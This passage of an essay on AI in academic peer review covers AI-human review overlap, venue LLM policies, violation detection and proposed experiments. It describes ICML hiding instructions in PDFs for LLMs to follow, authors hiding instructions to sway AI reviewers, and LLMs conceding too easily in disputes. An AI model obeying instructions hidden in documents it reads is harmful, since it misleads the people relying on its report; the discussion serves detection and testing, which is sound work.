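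The sevenfold gap somewhat exaggerates the difference. The limit of five criticisms kept the AI reviewers to the main problems, while human reviewers made about nine, including small points that nobody else would mention. Multiplying each rate by the number of criticisms in a typical review gives the average number of matches for one criticism in another review of the same kind. AI reviews average about 0.9 matches (0.21 × 4.2) and human reviews 0.27 (0.031 × 8.8), a threefold difference. At 0.9 matches per criticism, a second AI review still mostly repeats the first.

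AI reviewers overlap much less with people than with each other. An AI reviewer made 27.1% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, and another human made 25.8%. On this measure, the first AI report gives a panel about as many new criticisms as another human review would. Kim and colleagues conclude that a panel made up entirely of AI reviewers would probably reduce the diversity of perspectives.

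Baumann and colleagues found the same tendency in the text of ICLR reviews. They converted each review into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that are similar in content and language, and calculated a similarity score for pairs of reviews, with a maximum of 1. They did this for all 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, of which detection software had labelled 15,899 as fully AI-generated, and for simulated AI reviews of 60 papers. The last column of the table gives the difference in standard deviations.

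| Reviews compared | AI reviews | Human reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ICLR reviews, different papers | 0.486 | 0.467 (includes AI-assisted reviews) | 0.29 |
| Simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, different papers | 0.553 | 0.470 | 1.41 |
| Simulated by GPT-5.1, different papers | 0.646 | 0.470 | 3.55 |
| Simulated, same paper | 0.882 | 0.811 | 1.47 |

The effect among actual reviews is small. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of AI-written reviews is more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For simulated reviews of the same paper, the figure is about 85%. Even when both effects are measured between reviews of different papers, the simulated increase in similarity was four to nine times as large as the actual one.

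Part of the gap may come from labelling, since some reviews in the comparison group were partly written by AI. The simulations also used the same instructions every time, whereas real reviewers use different models, write their own prompts and sometimes supply their own notes. An official AI reviewer would run one system with one set of instructions on every paper, so the simulations are probably the better guide to what a venue would get. The figures for actual reviews are more relevant to reviewers who use AI privately.

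AI reviews can use similar text without sharing the same errors. GPT-5.1 used "if not, can you comment on" in its reviews of 13.3% of the papers, and Claude used "how does the method handle" for 21.7%, while the most common human phrases appeared for fewer than 1%. The similarity also extends beyond stock summaries. When Baumann and colleagues compared just the weaknesses and questions, the difference in similarity between AI and human reviews of the same paper grew from 1.47 to 1.93 standard deviations.

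The scores in the simulations are closer to what the model needs. The two AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other, compared with 0.15 between AI and human scores and 0.14 between human reviewers. If the AI scores agreed only because both reflected the qualities that human reviewers also see, their correlation would be about

0.15² / 0.14 ≈ 0.16.

The remaining 0.33 comes from what the AI reviewers share with each other but not with people. If all of it is error, their errors have a correlation of about 0.4 (0.33/0.84). Even an unlimited number of such AI reviewers would then be worth only about two and a half independent ones, by the formula for a panel's average. This is a rough estimate from 60 papers, and some of what the AI reviewers share may reflect real merit that people overlook.

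Other comparisons of human and AI reviews conflict. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, in which human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated those reviews above the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both results could easily be right, because reviews can each be good and still repeat one another.

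### Reviewers who already use AI

Keeping the official AI report from reviewers protects their independence only if they don't generate their own with a chatbot, which takes a few minutes. Venues can detect only some of this. In the ICML 2026 experiment, Kim and colleagues found that 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted to at least one prohibited use, and over a fifth of those under the ban admitted to using an LLM. For papers under the ban, the organisers hid instructions in each PDF telling any LLM reading it to include two randomly chosen phrases in its answer, but they found both phrases in only about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews.

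Gans's *What to do about AI referee reports* describes a paper that received five referee reports. Detection software classified two as entirely AI-generated and a third as AI-generated except for its opening description of the paper. If all three came from similar models with little human input, the editor had closer to three independent opinions than five.

When reviewers use AI tools privately, they are no longer a panel of independent reviewers, even if the official AI report isn't shared with them. In Gans's 2026 analysis, sharing the report can then improve review if reviewers use it for some of the work they were giving to private tools with similar errors. Giving it to only one reviewer may still be best.

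The condition about replacing private tools matters because using both reports can give the same errors more weight. In the example with three reviewers, suppose all of them already give a private AI tool a weight of 0.25, and the official system makes exactly the same errors as that tool. If the official report replaces the private one, the panel's variance stays at 0.25. If reviewers use both and give each a weight of 0.25, those errors have a total weight of 0.5, and the variance rises to 0.33.

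*Fighting Fire with Fire* predicts that an official report would reduce reviewers' private use of AI but not end it. Its stronger argument is that a journal can estimate how closely reviewers followed an official report, but not how closely they followed the output of private tools.

There is no sign so far that private use of LLMs has led to large shared errors at ICML. If LLMs had pushed all of a paper's reviewers far in the same wrong direction, papers' average scores would have varied more under the permissive policy than under the ban. Their standard deviation was 0.72 under the permissive policy and 0.74 under the ban. This is only weak evidence, because many reviewers under the ban used LLMs too.

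In the earlier essay, Gans suggested that editors generate an AI report themselves and use an LLM to identify what each referee adds to it. This would expose a referee who had only pasted in a chatbot's answer, but it would also undervalue honest referees, since about a quarter of a typical human reviewer's criticisms in the *Nature* study also appeared in an AI review. If a referee finds the same flaw as the AI report without having seen it, that is good evidence that the flaw is real. The editor should then give the flaw more weight, but can do so only if they know the referee worked independently.

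Gans's later paper proposes that journals compare sharing policies by experiment, randomly varying who receives the report and measuring how much reviewers disagree. This doesn't require knowing any paper's true quality. The model shows why it could work. When only one of two reviewers has the report, the AI's error widens the gap between their scores. When both have it, the same error moves both scores together and leaves the gap unchanged. Let *D*₀, *D*₁ and *D*₂ be the average squared gap between two reviewers when neither, one or both have the report. Then

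*D*₁ − (*D*₀ + *D*₂)/2 = *w*²*z*,

which is the part of the panel's error that adding reviewers can't remove. With *s* = *z* = 1 and a weight of 0.5, the gaps are 2, 1.5 and 0.5, and the formula gives 0.25.

Private use of chatbots would distort this test, because errors that both reviewers take from their own chatbots also leave the gap unchanged. NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment* could help measure that problem, because it records each reviewer's conversation with an LLM. If enough papers have two participating reviewers, the organisers could check whether both reviewers made the same criticisms after consulting the LLM separately.

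## Whether evidence and judgement can be kept apart

Someone has to decide what an AI system checks and which results it reports first, and those choices can sway the decision on a paper even when every finding is true. This is a difficulty for people who want AI to supply evidence and leave judgement to reviewers, because they assume that the two can be separated.

Suppose a tool checks a paper's experiments in 20 ways and its theory in two. A careful experimental paper might get a report with six true criticisms, while a theoretical paper of the same quality gets one. An area chair with 14 papers may well conclude that the theoretical paper is stronger. The tool gave no score, but its designers' choice of checks affected the comparison. The order of the findings also matters, because a report that opens by confirming the main theorem leaves a different impression from one that opens with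 three missing comparisons, even if both contain the same findings.

A tool can't avoid judgement by reporting everything, because nobody would read it all. The AI reviewers in the study of *Nature* papers could make only five criticisms each, so they had to choose which problems mattered most.

This objection doesn't favour AI verdicts, though, because a score depends on the same choices about what to check, and also on weights that nobody can see. Human reviewers are selective too, but their habits differ and each reviewer affects only a handful of papers, while an official tool makes the same selection for every submission.

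### When a check becomes a policy

Jessica Hullman of Northwestern University develops this objection in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026). Hullman distinguishes integrity checks from proxies for scientific quality. Integrity checks test whether a paper is what it claims to be, by looking for invented references, plagiarism, or missing code and data. Proxies for quality include whether the authors preregistered their analysis (filed a plan before collecting data), whether the result survives changes to the analysis, and whether it is statistically significant. Hullman examined 23 recent papers that linked machine-detectable signals to research quality, and argues that this literature moves from integrity checks to proxies for quality without justifying the step.

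The results of quality checks don't always match the quality of the research. If 90 of 100 versions of an analysis use the same faulty measurement, those 90 will probably agree, but their agreement is weak evidence that the claim is true. An AI model whose training data included the test questions will outscore other models every time someone repeats the test. Preregistration helps readers tell predictions from explanations that came later, but requiring it penalises exploratory work, which has driven much of the progress in machine learning.

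A venue can't observe scientific quality directly, so it rewards something visible that seems to go with quality. Authors learn what the venue checks and put their effort there. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Authors may then spend less time on better theory, which is harder for a tool to detect. In the blog post *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Hullman writes that checks built into review "stop being neutral diagnostics and become policy levers".

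Authors adapt to integrity checks too, but mostly in ways the venue wants. If a reference checker leads an author to make sure every reference exists, the paper improves. Even these checks need some judgement, since hospital researchers may have good reasons to withhold patient data.

The argument also applies to tools that only authors use, which *AI Should Verify, Not Judge, Scientific Work* favours. A report that no reviewer sees can't directly influence a decision, but it can still affect what authors choose to work on.

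Hullman thinks leaving the decision to a person doesn't solve the problem, because the tool has already drawn attention to some features of the paper and away from others. If its developers can't say what a flag implies, the average reviewer is unlikely to know either. The claim about authors rests mainly on economic theory, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

### What a significance check is worth

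Hullman gives a worked example in which the same check is useful for one purpose and worthless for another. It starts from a study's signal-to-noise ratio, Λ, which is the true effect divided by the standard error of the study's estimate. The study's result is

*z* = Λ + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. An exact repeat of the study has the same Λ but new noise. A result is significant if *z* is at least 1.96 in either direction, and it replicates if the repeat is significant in the same direction as the original. The distribution of Λ comes from a model that other researchers fitted to 100 psychology studies.

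A reviewer deciding whether to flag the study's claim as fragile might ask whether the study was sensitive enough, meaning that Λ is at least 2.8 in either direction, which gives about an 80% chance of a significant result. Or the reviewer might ask whether the effect really runs in the reported direction. The table shows how often the best possible decision would be right.

| What the reviewer knows | Right about sensitivity | Right about direction |
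|---|---|---|
| Neither signal | 79.4% | 78.3% |
| Whether the result was significant | 84.3% | 78.3% |
| Whether it replicated | 86.2% | 78.3% |
| Both | 92.5% | 78.3% |

Without the significance and replication signals, a reviewer who cares about sensitivity should flag every study, because only 20.6% are sensitive enough. Using both signals raises the share of correct decisions by 13 percentage points. A reviewer who cares about direction should flag nothing, because the reported direction is right 78.3% of the time. The signals don't change this decision, because even when both are unfavourable, the direction is more likely to be right than wrong.

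That result depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose missing a wrong direction is four times as bad as raising a false alarm. The reviewer should then flag any claim with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Without either signal the chance is 21.7%, so the reviewer would flag every study. A significant result brings the chance well below 20%, so the check now changes decisions and has some value. Whether a "neutral" check is useful can therefore depend on how bad someone considers each kind of mistake.

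These figures assume that reviewers use the information perfectly, and another field would need its own model. Replication also requires new data, so a tool that only reads papers could usually report just the significance.

### Four borderline findings

When an AI reviewer writes "The paper has no comparison with method X", it is making a factual claim that can be checked against the paper, and AI reviewers do sometimes overlook things that are there. Deciding whether the paper should have included the comparison takes judgement, because method X may solve a slightly different problem, need far more computing power, or have come out a week before the deadline. A tool can leave less to judgement by reporting more. If it adds that X scored 84% on the same test, and the paper claims a record with 82%, the area chair has evidence against a specific claim, not just a request for more work.

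The claim that a paper's idea appeared in 2019 combines evidence and judgement. A tool can find the earlier paper and put the matching passages side by side, which is evidence. Whether the passages express the same idea is a judgement, because it depends on how broadly one describes the idea. Venues also decide what counts as earlier work. In 2026, ICML told authors that all of their own submissions to the conference would count as prior work, so two papers submitted by one author on the same day can count against each other. ICML wanted to discourage authors from splitting one project into many papers.

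*"The sample is too small."* The number of participants is a fact, and so is the result of a power calculation once someone has chosen its inputs. For a study that compares two groups of *n* people, the signal-to-noise ratio is

Λ = *d*√(*n*/2),

where *d* is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. With 100 people in each group, the study has a 94% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 but only a 29% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which difference would matter. They also have to decide whether a small study is better than none, as it may be for a rare disease.

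Many grounds for desk rejection, apart from mechanical faults such as the wrong template, involve a threshold. ICLR, for example, said it would desk-reject 2026 submissions that made extensive use of LLMs without disclosing it, so someone has to decide what counts as extensive. The position-paper track at NeurIPS 2026 used a numerical threshold. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports that the track desk-rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, for substantial AI use. The organisers ran short stretches of each paper through Pangram, a classifier of AI-written text, and rejected papers in which it flagged at least half of the stretches. They also looked at the authors' declarations and at submission patterns.

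The share of text that a classifier flags as AI-written is evidence, but deciding that half is too much is a judgement, as is the rule that AI-written prose justifies rejecting a paper unread. The evidence may also be weaker than it looks, because if an author's style causes one false flag, it could cause others throughout the paper. In that case, 20 flags would be little stronger evidence than one.

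### The line that ICML drew

ICML 2026 tried to write down which uses of AI leave the judgement to the reviewer. Its conservative policy banned LLMs, except for incidental use in tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Its permissive policy divided the uses as follows.

| Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Uploading the paper to an LLM service that doesn't train on it and limits how long it keeps it | Uploading the paper to any other LLM service |
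| Asking questions to understand the paper and its background | Asking for a summary of the paper |
| Finding related work and its overlaps with the paper | Asking about the paper's quality, significance, strengths or weaknesses |
| Polishing a finished review | Asking for key points, an outline, questions for the authors or a full review |

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that they banned summaries because summarising would undermine human assessment. A summary contains no criticism, but it leaves out whatever its writer thinks unimportant, so the ban makes sense if selection is part of judgement. They allowed polishing because about 70% of the past reviewers they surveyed expected to use LLMs for it, and about 40% said a ban on writing help would hamper them. They knew this would rule out some ways of detecting violations,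 and admitted that parts of the policy were "not realistically enforceable".

ICML's policy separated understanding a paper from criticising it, which is not quite the same as separating evidence from judgement. A reviewer could ask an LLM whether an idea overlapped with earlier work but not what the paper's weaknesses were, even if the answer was a list of checkable errors. The policy didn't specify whether a reviewer could ask if step 3 of a proof was correct. Kim and colleagues found that 40.7% of reviewers under the permissive policy had used an LLM to check technical correctness, the task that supporters of AI evidence most want LLMs to do.

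Many reviewers broke the policy even where it was explicit. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban reported using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a forbidden use. The most common of these forbidden uses were brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2%), drafting an outline or part of the review (16.2%) and identifying strengths or weaknesses (14.8%). The survey over-represented award-winning reviewers, but correcting for this changed the two overall figures by less than a percentage point. It also excluded reviewers whom ICML had already caught breaking the policy.

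Besides their workload, reviewers often blamed uncertainty about what the policies allowed for violations, and some said it was "unclear if certain activity is allowed or should be allowed". Nearly a tenth of reviewers didn't know which of the two policies applied to them. Clearer rules might prevent some of these violations, but they wouldn't help much when a reviewer has too many papers.

### Catching violations

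The survey probably understates LLM use. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, an AI-text detector. It classified 52.2% of the reviews for papers under the ban as human-written (95% CI 45.9% to 58.4%), compared with 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy (95% CI 31.3% to 42.7%).

These intervals cover only sampling uncertainty, not the classifier's mistakes. Saha and colleagues tested Pangram on reviews from 2013 to 2017, before LLMs could have written them, and on AI-generated and AI-polished versions. It never labelled a fully human review as AI-written or mixed. If it works as well on recent reviews, an LLM was used in nearly half of the reviews under the ban. But the old reviews may have been in Pangram's training data, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

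Pangram is less reliable at distinguishing reviews that an LLM polished from reviews that it wrote. It labelled 3.1% of LLM-polished reviews as entirely AI-written. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, so if reviewers had polished half of them with an LLM, this error rate would produce more than 1,100 false accusations. Saha and colleagues conclude that venues can't enforce a rule that allows LLMs only for polishing. The same error may have inflated the estimate that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were entirely AI-written.

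ICML therefore relied on the instructions it had hidden in the PDFs, which contained two phrases chosen at random from a list of 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers found 795 reviews that broke the ban, written by 506 reviewers, and that a person checked each one. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers linked to them. It also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used LLMs in more than half of their reviews.

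The method mostly catches reviewers who upload the PDF to an LLM and paste in its answer. It flagged about 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, where nearly all survey respondents said they had used an LLM, and 1.5% under the ban. This suggests that the ban reduced the most careless use without ending it, but many reviewers had chosen their policy, so the two groups may have differed anyway.

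ICML caught hundreds of people breaking its ban on LLM use, so Baumann and colleagues go too far in calling its framework impossible to enforce. Their claim is much closer to the truth for the permissive policy, which allowed reviewers to have an LLM read the paper. The hidden phrases show that an LLM read it, but not whether the reviewer asked the LLM to explain a definition or to find weaknesses. ICML took no action over the reviews it flagged under that policy.

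The 497 rejections also show how a finding can become a decision. Each began with a checkable fact about a review, which people confirmed. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject the papers of reviewers who break the LLM policy "regardless of the merit of the submission", so papers were rejected because of findings about reviews of other work. The organisers made that judgement when they wrote the rule, which they published before anyone broke it.

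### Stating the assumptions

The line between evidence and judgement can be useful even if it is blurred, because many tasks fall clearly on one side of it, such as reporting that a reference does not exist or recommending rejection. Kim and colleagues asked ICML's reviewers and area chairs what LLMs should be allowed to do. Respondents broadly supported help with understanding papers, finding related work and editing, but were much less keen on LLMs identifying strengths and weaknesses or assessing originality. The prospect of violations didn't seem to change many people's preferred rules. Of the 723 who commented on this, 315 said imperfect compliance wouldn't change their preference and only 29 said it would.

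For tasks that fall between gathering evidence and making a judgement, a venue can at least name the specific task in its rules. A rule such as "You may ask an LLM whether a proof is correct, but you must check any error it reports" is much clearer than a ban on delegating critique. Kim and colleagues recommend worked examples and a form on which reviewers could say, for instance, that they had used an LLM to help verify Theorem 2.

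ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use an LLM to submit their first assessment, and counts it as misrepresentation if the final review differs substantially from it. Organisers can compare the two without having to classify every task as evidence or judgement. But a dishonest reviewer could have an LLM write the first assessment too, and ICLR would then depend on the same imperfect detectors.

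Hullman wants developers of AI tools to state the assumptions behind each check. The table summarises the paper's example, a tool that reruns a study's analysis in many reasonable ways.

| What to state | Answer for the robustness check |
|---|---|
| What the venue wants to know | Whether the claim that a new technique beats earlier ones is credible |
| What the tool measures | The share of analyses in which the result stays significant and in the same direction |
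| How the venue uses it | Experts examine papers with a low share and may reject them |
| What has to be true | Every analysis is justified and addresses the same question, and credible claims pass more often |
| When the check fails | The analyses address different questions or share a faulty measurement |
| How reviewers may misread it | As the probability that the claim is true |
| How authors may adapt | By avoiding ideas that work well on some tests and badly on others |

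The last row is a real drawback. Hullman suggests that a filter like this might have discouraged early work on LLMs. Listing the drawback doesn't show whether the check is worth having, but it gives authors and reviewers something definite to dispute. Hullman also thinks such a filter is more realistic than waiting for an AI reviewer that nobody can game, which is the condition Baumann and colleagues set for using one. Authors can tailor their papers to any fixed set of signals.

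Some evidence suggests that a machine can apply a standard well once people have spelled it out. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems that do research, graded AI-written papers with rubrics based on conditions that scientists had set before reading the papers. The automated grades agreed with all 41 expert judgements on whether a paper had pursued the direction it was supposed to, but agreed only about 69% of the time on quality and impact. The benchmark's designers left it to experts, rather than the rubrics, to distinguish papers that build on earlier work from those that merely cite it.

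## What would make AI assistance trustworthy

A venue can turn most of the disagreements about AI in peer review into conditions that its own tool has to meet. Each condition takes time or money, or loses useful findings, so the venue needs a good reason for it and a way to test whether it works.

### Reports that people can check and answer

Every finding in an AI report should quote the passage it is based on. A reader can then look up the passage instead of searching the whole paper, and software can reject any finding whose quotation doesn't appear in the text. People still need to check a random sample to see whether the quotations support the findings, because an AI can quote a paper accurately and still be wrong about it, as Claude Opus 4.5 was about the air pollution paper.

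A strict rule that every finding must quote the paper would discard true findings about missing information, such as an unreported number of dropouts, because there is no text to quote. Current tools already tend to miss these omissions. For such findings, the tool could list the sections it searched and quote the sentence that made the missing information necessary.

The tool's report should also leave out any score or recommendation, because an area chair can't check a number against the paper. The venue then loses an estimate that might have improved its decisions. To find out how much it is losing, the venue can have the tool rate every paper and seal the ratings until the decisions are final, so the ratings can't influence them.

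A report without a score can still convey a verdict through harsh wording. To check for this, the venue could ask people to guess the sealed ratings, both from the reports alone and from versions that state the same findings in neutral language. Some guesses will be right because bad papers have more flaws. But if people guess much worse from the neutral versions, the original wording was conveying a verdict.

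Authors should be able to answer the AI's report before anyone relies on it, since they can spot a false finding fastest. This adds a step to a tight schedule, and a person has to settle the disputes, because LLMs can concede too easily in an argument. The venue can record how many findings authors dispute and how often that person agrees with them. If authors are hardly ever right, the venue could save everyone time by inviting replies only to the most serious findings.

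### Reviewers and editors who decide for themselves

Reviewers should record their own assessment before they see the AI report. Otherwise nobody, including the reviewer, can tell how much the report changed it. This doesn't stop reviewers from being too easily persuaded, but it lets the venue compare their assessments from before and after they saw the report. The report is helping if reviewers lower their scores after correct findings, but reviewers who lower their scores just as much after false findings are deferring to it.

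The drawback is that reviewers have to go back to a paper they thought they had finished. Chen and colleagues describe earlier research in which ChatGPT helped reviewers summarise papers and phrase their judgements but saved them no time overall, because they had to check what it wrote.

A named person should have the power and the time to overrule the tool. In the study of *Nature* papers, scientists spent nearly ten minutes on each criticism they rated. At that pace, an associate chair at CHI 2027 with about 15 papers and four AI criticisms of each would need more than nine hours to check them all. If a venue can't provide that time, it should make the tool report fewer findings.

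Checking everything is even less practical for the organisers of a large conference. CSPaper's *AAAI First to Pilots AI-Assisted Peer Review, Stirring Global Academia*, a forum summary of AAAI's plans for 2026, listed a human check of every AI output. Checking the 22,977 reviews at five minutes each would have taken more than 1,900 hours. In the pilot itself, people inspected only the reviews that another model had flagged.

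A venue can check whether human oversight of the tool works by comparing how often people overrule it with how often it is wrong. Suppose experts audit a sample and conclude that 14% of the tool's findings are wrong, but area chairs dismiss only 3% of findings. Even if every dismissal was correct, the area chairs let 11 of every 14 wrong findings stand.

### Error rates and manipulation

Venues should publish the tool's error rates for each field and type of paper, because an average can hide poor performance on theory papers behind good performance on experimental ones. Cox and colleagues suggest that AI tools could disadvantage qualitative, design-led and other less conventionally structured work. A tool could easily flag an unfamiliar structure as a flaw.

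Precision is fairly cheap to measure. If about 14% of findings are wrong, experts have to check about

1.96² × 0.14 × 0.86 / 0.05² ≈ 185

findings to estimate the error rate in one field to within five percentage points. At nearly ten minutes each, this takes about 30 hours of expert time, or somewhat more because findings about the same paper are related. The venue would have to repeat the audit whenever it changed models. Recall is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper. That is why researchers plant them.

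The tool also has to withstand manipulation by authors who want a favourable report. Authors can hide instructions to an LLM in a PDF, as ICML did to catch reviewers, or have another LLM rewrite the paper until the criticisms disappear. In a good test, the venue gives a team papers with known errors, a small budget and a few days to make the tool stop reporting the errors without correcting them. The venue then counts how many the tool still finds.

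This condition conflicts with openness. Echtler asked CHI to publish its rubric or prompt and name its model. That would help outsiders look for bias, but it would also let authors practise against the tool. A venue could publish these details after making its decisions and change the prompt the following year, but a new prompt won't help much if the weakness lies in the model.

### Confidentiality and disclosure

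An unpublished manuscript can contain personal data about study participants and ideas that competitors would want, so venues need to control where it goes. They also want editors and authors to know when AI shaped a review. Their current rules pursue these aims in very different ways.

Elsevier, one of the largest journal publishers, sets out its rules in *Generative AI policies for journals*. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) explains the rules of PREreview, a website where researchers publish reviews of preprints. The computer architecture conference ISCA bans generative AI from reviewing altogether in its *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*. According to Chen and colleagues, the computer vision conference CVPR banned LLMs from review writing in 2025.

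| Venue | Can reviewers give the manuscript to an AI tool? | What AI can help with | What reviewers must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | No part of it | The language and structure of the review, and background literature searches, with a private tool only | The tool and its purpose, except for basic spelling and grammar checks |
| PREreview | Never a whole preprint | Ideas, structure and polishing | Any use beyond occasional polishing |
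| ISCA | No | Nothing | Not applicable |
| CVPR 2025 | No | No part of writing or translating a review | Not applicable |

Elsevier defines a private tool as one that does not retain, reuse, share or learn from what the user submits. Its rule lets reviewers use AI for help with prose, but they can't give even a private tool any part of the manuscript. This prevents most of the checking that supporters of AI evidence want, such as verifying a proof or comparing a paper with its code.

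Elsevier could solve this by providing a tool itself. Its head of generative AI policy says in *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) that the company is working on AI features for reviewers in its own editorial systems. Its editors already have private tools there for finding reviewers, matching papers to journals and detecting duplicate submissions.

Polishing a review with an AI tool can also reveal what is in the paper. ISCA treats giving a draft review to a non-confidential tool as indirect disclosure of the submission. It also expects committee members to destroy their copies of submissions, and notes that this would be hard to enforce if they had used an LLM. A model running on the reviewer's own computer would avoid most of these problems, but CVPR banned local models too, so confidentiality can't be its only concern. CHI 2026 was less strict. It told reviewers to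 avoid online tools that might store or process a paper in ways that compromise confidentiality, so reviewers had to work out for themselves which tools were safe.

A venue has no good way to test whether an AI company keeps the manuscripts it receives. The venue could submit dummy papers containing an invented phrase and see whether the company's later models reproduce it, but a negative result would prove little. The venue has to rely on contracts and audits, or run an open model on its own computers and perhaps get worse reports.

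Confidentiality matters less to PREreview because preprints are public. Sansing still objects to uploading whole preprints, since their text could end up in training data without the authors' consent. PREreview mainly wants readers to know who or what wrote a review. If a reviewer declares AI use, the review carries the label "AI-supported review", goes into the public domain and doesn't appear on the reviewer's ORCID record, a public list of a researcher's work. Reviewers don't have to declare occasional help with grammar, because PREreview doesn't want readers to think less of people writing in a second language.

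These rules give reviewers who disclose their use of AI less credit than reviewers who hide it. PREreview treats concealment as a violation of its code of conduct, but has to infer it from signs such as one person publishing several long, identically structured reviews in a short time. A venue can estimate how well its disclosure rule works by comparing the share of reviewers who declare AI use with the share who admit to it in an anonymous survey.

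Automatic logs are more dependable than declarations. *AI's latest casualty*, a forum post about ICML's enforcement of its LLM ban, argues that peer review breaks down when judgements can no longer be traced. *Fighting Fire with Fire* notes that a journal that runs AI inside its own system can log how people use it and measure whether it changes reviewers' behaviour. But reviewers who know that organisers can read their questions may go back to a private chatbot, so as few people as possible should have access to the logs.

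### What venues have tried

Several of these conditions are already in use somewhere, though rarely together.

| Condition | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Findings quote their evidence | Researchers have tried it, including in the study of *Nature* papers |
| No score or recommendation | AAAI tried it on a whole conference in 2026 |
| Reviewers record their own view first | ICLR 2027 requires it of reviewers who use an LLM |
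| Authors can answer the report | CHI 2027 planned it for administrative problems |
| Published error rates | AAAI's organisers published recall by type of error; rates by field are a proposal |
| Confidential manuscripts | Many venues have rules, which differ widely |
| Disclosure and logs | Elsevier and PREreview require disclosure; ICLR 2027 and the NeurIPS experiment also keep records of exchanges with LLMs |
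| Tests against manipulation | Baumann and colleagues tested general-purpose models; they propose such tests for any tool that a venue uses at scale |
| A person with the power and time to overrule | Two reviewers at the "la Caixa" Foundation overruled 38% of the AI's flags; guaranteed time is a proposal |

CHI's chairs have promised to report on their tools after the 2027 conference. In August 2026, Cox and colleagues set out to describe each tool by answering the same questions, including how they had tested it, what its limitations were and where human judgement came in. The post-conference report would be most useful if it included how many papers each tool flagged and how many flags people overruled. Breaking both numbers down by type of research would help answer the chairs' question about less conventional work.

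### Varying who receives the report

Meeting all these conditions doesn't guarantee that reviewers stay independent of the AI report. To test this, a journal can run the experiment that Gans proposes. With two reviewers per paper, it could work like this:

1. Randomly divide the papers into three groups. Neither reviewer gets the AI report in the first group, one does in the second, and both do in the third.
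2. Tell all reviewers the same thing about whether they might receive a report, so that their expectations don't differ between groups.
3. Collect both scores before the reviewers see each other's.
4. Square the gap between the two scores for each paper, and average the results within each group.
5. Take the average for the group in which one reviewer had the report, and subtract the midpoint of the averages for the other two groups.

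If the report pushes both reviewers' scores in the same direction, the answer is above zero. In the earlier example, it is 0.25 when reviewers give the AI half the weight. If errors follow a bell curve, the journal would need about 830 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from zero at the 5% significance level. If reviewers give the AI only a quarter of the weight, the answer falls to 0.0625, and each group needs about 16,000 papers. A large conference could detect heavy reliance on the report in a single year, but even ICML has too few papers to detect light reliance.

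The experiment also can't show whether the report's influence was good or bad. If both reviewers learn of a real flaw from the report that people usually miss, their scores move together just as they would if both had copied a mistake from it. In practice, a reviewer without the official report can also easily generate another one, and Gans notes that the best policy depends on whether reviewers comply and what it costs to monitor them.

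### Planting errors that the tool misses

Planted errors can show whether a report's influence is harmful, because the organisers know what reviewers should have found. The four-group experiment described earlier would measure several kinds of deference. A venue that mainly wants to know whether reviewers stop searching needs only two groups:

1. Collect unpublished papers from authors who agree to take part, and have specialists put two serious errors into each.
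2. Run the tool on each altered paper several times. Keep the papers in which it always finds one planted error and always misses the other.
3. Save one report per paper, so that everyone who receives a report on that paper sees the same one.
4. Randomly give reviewers either the paper alone or the paper with its report, and allow both groups the same amount of time.
5. Have someone who doesn't know which reviewers had the report judge which errors each review identifies.
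6. Compare how often the two groups found the error that the tool missed.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 20% of reviewers find this error without the report and 8% find it with the report. The drop of 12 percentage points measures overreliance. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, each group needs about

7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.12² ≈ 127

reviews, or roughly 130. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The reviews should cover many papers and kinds of error, because 130 reviews of a single paper would mostly show how people respond to that paper.

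A 12-point drop in each reviewer's chance of finding the error leads to a larger drop for a panel. If three reviewers search independently, the chance that at least one finds the error falls from 49% to 22%.

An experiment with 130 reviews per group can't show that a tool is safe. If the detection rate fell from 20% to 15%, the experiment would need about 900 reviews per group to detect the drop reliably. A venue that finds no significant difference in an experiment this small should report how large a drop it could have missed.

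In return, reviewers are more likely to catch an error that the tool does find. Suppose the report raises detection of such errors from 40% to 90%. A single reviewer then finds more errors overall if the tool catches more than about 19% of all errors. If three reviewers all read the report, the tool has to catch more than about 55%, because the panel would have found most of those errors without help. With these numbers, AAAI's full system, which found 64% of planted errors, would help both a single reviewer and a panel of three. A single request to the model, which found 43%, would help a single reviewer but lead the panel to find fewer errors.

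### The ethics of planted errors

A planted error could get a live submission rejected, so this experiment should be run in a mock conference. The authors should approve the changes to their papers and receive the reviews afterwards, with a list of the planted errors so they can tell which criticisms apply to the original. The organisers should mark the altered copies and later delete them, since a convincing false version could mislead people if it circulated.

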